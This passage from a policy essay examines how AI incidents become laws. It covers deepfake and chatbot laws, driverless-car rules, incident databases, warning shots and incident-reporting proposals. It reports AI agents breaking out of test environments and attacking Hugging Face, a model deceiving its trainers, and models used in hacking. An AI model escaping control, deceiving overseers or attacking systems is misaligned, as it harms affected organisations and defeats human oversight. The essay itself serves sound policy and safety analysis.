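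California's suspension of Cruise was a quick and severe penalty, but it applied to only one company. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. California could act without a new law because companies needed its permission to operate. It was also easy to argue that the problem was Cruise's dishonesty.

The main new federal duty came from a regulator. In 2021, between the two accidents, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025. A new SELF DRIVE Act came before the House in 2026 and, like the first, combined a safety duty with more exemptions and limits on state rules. The United States still has no general federal safety law for driverless cars.

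### What separated these cases?

| Case | Identifiable victims | Simple remedy | Cost to powerful firms | Support across parties | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, US | Yes, many of them schoolgirls | Yes; punish sharing, remove images | Low | Almost unanimous | Federal and state laws |
| Deepfakes, EU | Yes | Yes; ban one kind of product | Low for most | Broad | Ban, in a law that also delayed other duties |
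| Chatbots and minors | Yes | Partly; warnings are simple, safe design is not | Low for warnings, high for a ban | Broad on the aim | State laws |
| Driverless cars | Yes | No; people dispute how safe is safe enough | High | Divided on details | Action against single firms, crash reporting |

All four cases had identifiable victims, so victims alone don't explain why only some led to new laws. The results fit better with the explanation that laws pass quickly when they cost industry little. Few companies publicly defend making nude pictures of strangers, whereas a strict safety standard for cars could keep a company's main product off the road. The two Californian chatbot bills also fit this explanation.

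Simple remedies also usually cost less, so the effects of simplicity and cost are hard to separate. States that can already suspend a car company also have less need for a new law. Four cases are too few to determine how much each factor contributed. But the laws that passed fit the pattern of the older disasters, in which a short rule that closed an obvious gap did best. Rules to contain rogue agents would probably look more like car safety standards than like a ban on nudification apps. They would affect the companies' most important research, and the 2026 incidents had no victims the public knew by name.

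### How often do recorded AI incidents get a response?

Famous cases can't show how often AI harms lead to laws, so a larger collection is useful. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. Only 48, or 5%, had at least one report that the editors tagged as a response. The tag was intended for statements by the companies responsible, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were official company statements. Most of the others described reactions by people such as victims, parents and legislators.

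The study found that incidents led to a response more often when it was unclear whom to blame. In about 9% of incidents, nobody knew who had made the AI system or who had used it. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and they made up 29% of the incidents with a response. About 15% of them led to a response, compared with less than 4% of incidents in which one known organisation had both built and run the system. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims of anonymous deepfakes demand new laws because they have nobody to hold responsible under the old ones. But the numbers are small and depend on what a few editors chose to tag. The Westfield case alone supplied 21 of the 163 reports.

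Popchanovska and colleagues studied a much larger set of 9,705 entries from three databases, using one news article for each. With a language model, they found some response in about 6,900 of them. Of these, between 33.5% and 44.6% mentioned legal, regulatory or enforcement action, depending on the database. The highest share came from the largest database, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That share falls to about 29% if we include the database's entries with no reported response.

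Even these figures are weak evidence about new laws, because the category includes newly filed lawsuits and investigations that may lead nowhere. News outlets also prefer stories with a court case or a fine, which pushes the figures up. The figures could also be too low, because the study drew on only one article per entry, usually the first that the database linked, and so would miss a law passed a year later. For example, an early article about Westfield could not have mentioned the Take It Down Act. Neither study shows what share of AI incidents leads to a new rule, but it is presumably far lower than the share that leads to any legal action.

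### Do narrow laws make broader ones more likely?

Narrow laws might prepare governments for larger dangers. The EU's ban requires companies to prevent foreseeable misuse and suggests safeguards such as training models to refuse requests, filtering their outputs and detecting abuse. Companies use similar methods to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, so a regulator that learns to judge these safeguards under the ban could apply some of that knowledge to weapons risks. Not all of the skills transfer, because checking whether an app produces nude images is much easier than checking whether a laboratory can contain an AI agent that looks for ways to escape.

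Narrow laws can also draw legislators into broader AI regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act and a bill to test advanced AI for loss of control. California passed its chatbot law and its law on frontier models in the same session, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart. In California, at least, acting on a narrow harm did not eliminate the demand for a broader law.

Some evidence points to the opposite effect. Cruz, for example, decided to cancel a committee meeting on AI bills and focus on child safety. Members of the European Parliament postponed duties on systems that affect jobs and safety, but they could tell voters that they had banned nudification apps. Understaffed national authorities will also have to choose which parts of the AI Act to enforce first.

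Researchers could test this by comparing American states that passed deepfake or chatbot laws early with similar states that did not, and counting how many in each group later regulated frontier models. They would need to account for states, such as California, that regulate technology more readily and would probably have passed both kinds of law anyway.

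## What should advocates of AI safety rules do?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about how much an accident would help their cause. If it would frighten the public into demanding rules anyway, advocates should focus on designing good ones. If it would mostly cause confusion, they first have to teach people what such an accident means.

### The argument over warning shots

Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, takes the second view. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning shot only if people already know that it would show AI to be dangerous, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. The main evidence is Elmore's own experience of finding ChatGPT instantly persuasive, but only after years of thinking about language and computers. Elmore cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model deceived its trainers as a failed warning shot. Safety researchers had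 long agreed that such behaviour would be a reason to stop, but then argued over whether this case counted.

Elmore also considers it callous to hope for a disaster, and thinks the hope distracts people from preventing one. Whether it is callous is a moral question that no event could settle. But advocates can plan for a disaster without hoping for one, as hospitals do for earthquakes.

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern explains why calling an incident a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. Nothing terrible has happened yet, so a sceptic can always call it an "easily patched minor bug". Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023 and became a running joke. Gwern expects that early misbehaviour by weak models will look clumsy or even endearing, and that people will be used to it by the time a model can do real damage.

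Others expected governments to act with much less prompting. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Barnett therefore wanted advocates to focus on the quality of regulation. Stefan Schubert had made a similar point about a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which people forgot AI disasters as quickly as oil spills. Schubert thought that harm from a poorly understood technology that grew more powerful every year would alarm people far more than another spill.

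### Who was right about July 2026?

Schubert was right that an AI failure would draw attention. After the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August, and 15 Republican state attorneys general separately told the company to preserve its records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026). But no federal law had followed by December, so the events support the forecast of alarm better than the forecast of good rules. Barnett's prediction has eight years left, although in 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, one of the signs that had encouraged the prediction. Novelty may also matter less than Schubert thought, since the *Exxon Valdez* spill was a familiar kind of accident and still led to a strict law.

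The confusion Elmore predicted lasted only five days, until OpenAI identified its own agents. As Elmore expected, people interpreted the attack through ideas they already held. The attack was furthest from meeting Elmore's third condition, because it pointed to no single next step. But members of Congress wrote dozens of bills before most voters could have absorbed a theory of AI risk, so officials may need less preparation than the public.

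The evidence on Gwern's view is also mixed. The attack was skilful, not clumsy, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. But some people did find the lack of serious harm reassuring, which Astral Codex Ten compares to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. That comparison is fair only if we have other reasons to expect worse, as we do with hurricanes because we have seen many earlier storms. The main reason to expect worse from AI agents is that their abilities are improving quickly, which is good evidence that they could do more harm, but not that they will.

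Gwern's view does better on the incidents before July. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several break-ins. Over the following winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages. The first case led to one sleepy congressional hearing and the others to almost nothing, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*

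The essay's explanation is that the July attack made a good story and the AI companies stressed its importance, whereas Anthropic had put the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document. This is plausible, but the July attack also had an American victim that had already disclosed it, and no human had directed it. Still, it would take little effort to ask companies to describe each serious incident in a short, separate notice.

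### Bills in a drawer

The most detailed plan for using an AI crisis comes from the British policy institute Chatham House. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules nearly impossible now, but that a crisis could briefly change this. Wilkinson and colleagues think the outcome would depend on how people frame the event, whether anyone has recognized authority to act, whether institutions already exist, and whether the main players' interests align.

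They draw these factors from three crises. The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries were there to respond. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job. COVID-19 did by far the most harm but led to few lasting international arrangements, partly because governments blamed one another. The researchers chose the three cases for their variety, so they can't show which factor matters most.

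Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements in advance, with a fixed core and parts they can add to suit the crisis. Their best example is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cut a further group of gases. A draft had been ready for years before enough governments agreed to it. They did so without a disaster, which supports drafting early because a finished text is useful whenever the politics change. The researchers call their approach "explicitly second-best", since they would prefer governments to agree before a crisis.

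For national laws, gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, such as the three-page Treasury proposal that began the US bank rescue of 2008. That proposal also shows the danger of brevity, because it gave the Treasury secretary enormous discretion and barred courts from reviewing the decisions. The House voted down the first bill based on it, and the final law was far longer and added several layers of oversight. A short AI bill should therefore at least specify who gets the power, who can check its use, and when the duties begin. The long wait for the cyber incident reporting rule shows why a start date matters.

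Drafting rules is cheap, since a few lawyers can do it in months. The main risk is that the text will become outdated. For example, a 2024 bill on testing before release would not have covered the July attack. After the attack, Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Common Dreams that the government needs to be able to see what is happening inside the companies themselves.

Having a bill ready helps with only one of the six steps from an accident to a lasting rule, so advocates who only write bills leave the other five unaddressed. If each step has a 70% chance of success, raising that one to 95% increases the chance of completing all six from about 12% to 16%.

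### Staff, sponsors and both parties

Advocates need someone in Congress to take up their draft. gabsherm advises them to spend years getting to know the staff who write bills, because members listen to people they trust before they listen to outside experts. Industry is far ahead, with more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. gabsherm acknowledges, though, that the essay's three precedents (the bank rescue, the Patriot Act and the cyber reporting law) all came from people inside government or close to it. They show that insiders' proposals do well in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence that outsiders can get the same result by building relationships. Advocates might do better to help officials write proposals that the officials regard as their own.

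These relationships are expensive, and staff often change jobs. An organisation that depends on access may also become reluctant to criticise the people who provide it.

Support in both parties is harder to build. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argued in 2025 that Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats, that Democrats did not care enough to make it a priority, and that voters supported safety rules in polls but voted on other issues. Leicht warned that Republicans would notice if advocates renamed the same proposals "AI security". Leicht also warned against "poisoned wins", such as state laws that would tie the movement to unpopular regulation.

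Some of this is out of date. Voters cared more about AI in the 2026 midterms, and Democrats now compete over plans to regulate it. The advice against state laws also looks weaker, because California's law is one of the few binding American rules that might apply to the July attack. Leicht's point about cost holds up better. A cheap rule can pass quietly with votes from both parties, while an expensive one gives someone a reason to make it a partisan issue. Since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, reporting and investigation rules are a better request than a pause, at least at first.

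Advocates can also look for rules that officials want for other reasons. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, which any government would want to withstand. Whittlestone insists that the shared purpose be genuine, because officials who feel tricked won't listen a second time. The 15 Republican attorneys general are promising allies because they enforce state laws, which gives them their own reasons to want records from AI companies and to resist federal preemption.

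### Finding out what happened

Reporting and investigation address attribution, the second of the six steps. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system modelled on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

1. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer writes a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not threaten national security.
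2. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident, even if nobody is hurt.
3. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
4. The agency gets enough access to the model and its records to investigate the cause.
5. It can then require every relevant developer, not just the one that had the incident, to fix the weakness.

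The second step is the cleverest because it captures near misses without requiring a list of every possible accident. But a developer that makes vague claims will have fewer incidents to report, so an independent party would have to approve the claims first. The fifth step would stop companies from treating an accident as one firm's mistake.

Crash investigations have made flying much safer, which is encouraging. An AI model is harder to investigate than an engine, because researchers can't yet reliably explain why it made a particular decision. They can still learn a good deal from records, as METR and Redwood did when they read transcripts and corrected the public account of the July agents' motives. Aviation investigators, like the Chemical Safety Board, don't write the rules they may need to criticise. Ortega would have one agency both investigate failures and write the rules, but advocates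 should probably ask for two separate agencies.

Ortega's proposal, as written, covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed the July attack. Ortega notes that the same method could also cover models used inside a company. The other drawbacks are familiar from cybersecurity, where companies fear lawsuits and an understaffed agency can be overwhelmed by trivial reports.

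### When should one country warn another?

An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, so governments also need to agree on which incidents to tell one another about. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria and tests them on ten incidents. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause. Later ones cover the harm done, whether it could spread or be undone, and whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other countries share. Under these criteria, five incidents called for an international response, two for a warning, and three for neither.

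The criteria would improve on existing law in two ways. First, some events trigger a response even if they have hurt no one, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. Most reporting duties in California's law and the EU's AI Act begin only after harm. Second, officials can assess related small incidents together, as European financial regulators do with computer failures. That could help with harms like AI fraud, which rarely produce a single shocking event.

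The July attack would probably have met the loss-of-control condition. But Gomez and colleagues rated another case in that category, in which an autonomous agent acted against people's intentions, as deserving only a warning, so officials would still have to use judgement. The researchers also picked the test incidents themselves, so the test doesn't show how often the criteria would raise false alarms among thousands of ordinary reports. Governments will ignore a system that raises a false alarm every week.

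Wilkinson and colleagues also propose joint investigations, in which several governments examine the evidence and agree on the cause. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows what can happen without them. However, joint findings are slow, and intelligence agencies may have to reveal how they got their information.

### Teaching people before the event

Elmore wants to teach the public a general view of AI risk, because people will take any specific scenario for a prediction and stop paying attention when something else happens. PauseAI's simple version of this view is that if a technology behaves dangerously and nobody understands why, people should stop and investigate. There is little evidence that teaching this would change how people react to an accident, and mass campaigns are slow and expensive. People can also accept that AI is dangerous but still reject a pause.

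In experiments on near misses, people became more cautious when they learned what had almost happened, and less cautious when they heard only that they had escaped. Advocates could therefore practise explaining what an incident almost caused, and officials could rehearse their own explanations in the crisis exercises that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. These explanations have to be accurate. If an AI agent only read a hospital's menu, for example, advocates should not claim that it almost switched off the ventilators.

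### How using a crisis can backfire

A rule passed in a hurry may address the wrong problem. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026), a law professor, thinks this nearly happened in July. OpenAI described models so capable that they broke free, which made a kill switch sound like the answer. Klonick instead blames the company for switching off safeguards and building a poor test environment, and would require incident reports, outside audits, security standards for tests, and liability. Bad rules are also hard to replace, as cookie notices show. Klonick's criticism of the House kill switch bill is a little unfair, because the bill would also make companies report incidents, as Klonick mentions. But the general advice is good, and advocates should be able to say which part of a proposal would have prevented the accident.

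Advocates may be tempted to skip that test. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that some US officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before 11 September 2001 and used the attacks as their excuse. It suggests that prepared politicians might use a minor AI disaster to bring about a ban on superintelligence. This is a fair description of how politics works, but Iraq is an alarming model because many people concluded that officials had misled them about the reasons for the war. Advocates who want a ban could say openly that it would not have prevented the accident, but that the accident is evidence of a wider danger.

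Fear can also lead to secrecy or an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent more on science and missiles. Officials who come to see AI as a weapon may want to own it. Klonick recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, which are national security powers, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Another legal writer, Alan Rozenshtein, thinks those controls already work as a kill switch without proper legal protections. Officials can use such powers quickly, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are used for safety or to punish a company officials dislike. Advocates can ask for court review and published reasons. They can also ask for expiry dates on emergency powers but not on ordinary safety duties, which could otherwise lapse as the US chemical security programme did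 when Congress failed to renew it.

Exaggeration is a relatively easy mistake for safety advocates to avoid. Astral Codex Ten points out that supporters of open models spread the story that a Chinese model had made a "heroic stand" at Hugging Face, when it had analysed the records after the break-in. Safety advocates could make a similar mistake by calling every odd output an escape attempt. Each exaggeration gives sceptics a real example to cite when they dispute the next accurate report.

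The last hazard is trading away state laws for a weak federal one. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that Altman was in Washington a week after OpenAI's admission to argue for a quick release of its latest model. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks on a federal AI law, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the law would let the industry police itself. A company's support doesn't make a bill weak. Advocates should still decide before a crisis what they would accept in exchange for preemption, because they may have only hours to answer during one. A reasonable minimum is that state laws stay in force until the federal duties begin, and that the federal law overrides only state rules on the same subject.

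### An example: the lights go out

Suppose an AI agent, while working on an unrelated task, gets into a US utility's control system and cuts the power to three million people for two days. At first the utility knows only that switches opened without an order. People blame old equipment, the weather or foreign hackers. After Spain's blackout in April 2025, many people suspected a cyberattack within hours. Seven weeks later, the government reported that a voltage surge had caused the blackout and that it had found no sign of a cyberattack.

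| When | What an advocate needs |
|---|---|
| Before | A short bill on records and investigation; a sponsor in each party; grid engineers who have agreed to speak; a decision on preemption |
| First week | A request that the utility and AI companies save their records; a statement of what nobody knows yet |
| Once investigators report | A plain account of the cause and of what almost happened; the bill, adjusted to fit the findings |
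| Rest of the year | Separate proposals for the grid regulator and for Congress; people to follow the drafting and defend the starting date |

The most useful part of the bill would be a duty for AI companies to search their records. Ortega's 24-hour limit starts when a developer discovers an incident, but this developer may not know that its agent caused a blackout. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only because it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. The bill could let investigators require AI companies to preserve their records and check them for contact with the utility's network. To protect customers' privacy, the search could cover only the affected systems and dates. The criteria for warning other countries need a similar change, since an unexplained blackout could fail the first question, about whether AI was a cause. Officials should keep such cases open until they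 know the answer.

In the first week after a failure that AI may have caused, advocates should ask the companies involved to save their records. This is urgent because companies may delete the evidence on a routine schedule, and it is right whether or not AI was responsible. Advocates should not yet blame AI, even if there is a suspicious clue. Suppose AI agents cause one in 100 large power cuts, and that a clue such as commands arriving at inhuman speed appears in 90% of those cases and 5% of the others. When the clue appears, the chance that AI was responsible is only about 15%, so an advocate who blamed it would usually be wrong.

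Even if investigators find that an AI agent was responsible, the first binding rules may not apply to the company that made it. Federal regulators have clear authority over grid reliability and could tighten utilities' duties, but Congress would have to pass a law to impose a duty on AI developers.

Winning a new safety rule after an AI failure could take more than a year. In August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, partly because an Ohio utility's alarm software had failed. A joint investigation published its final report eight months later. Congress didn't make grid reliability standards mandatory until August 2005, two years after the blackout, although supporters had proposed this since the 1990s. Advocates would need enough money and staff to keep working long after news coverage ends.

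Investigators might also conclude only that an AI agent was probably involved. Opponents would then attack the finding, much as the chemical industry used the arson finding after the explosion in West, Texas. The safest proposals make sense under several explanations, as the main provisions of the Oil Pollution Act did. Keeping records and isolating control systems from the internet would help whether the intruder was a rogue agent, a criminal or a foreign government. A pause in AI development would make sense under only the first of these explanations, so its supporters would have to wait for stronger evidence or argue for it on other grounds.
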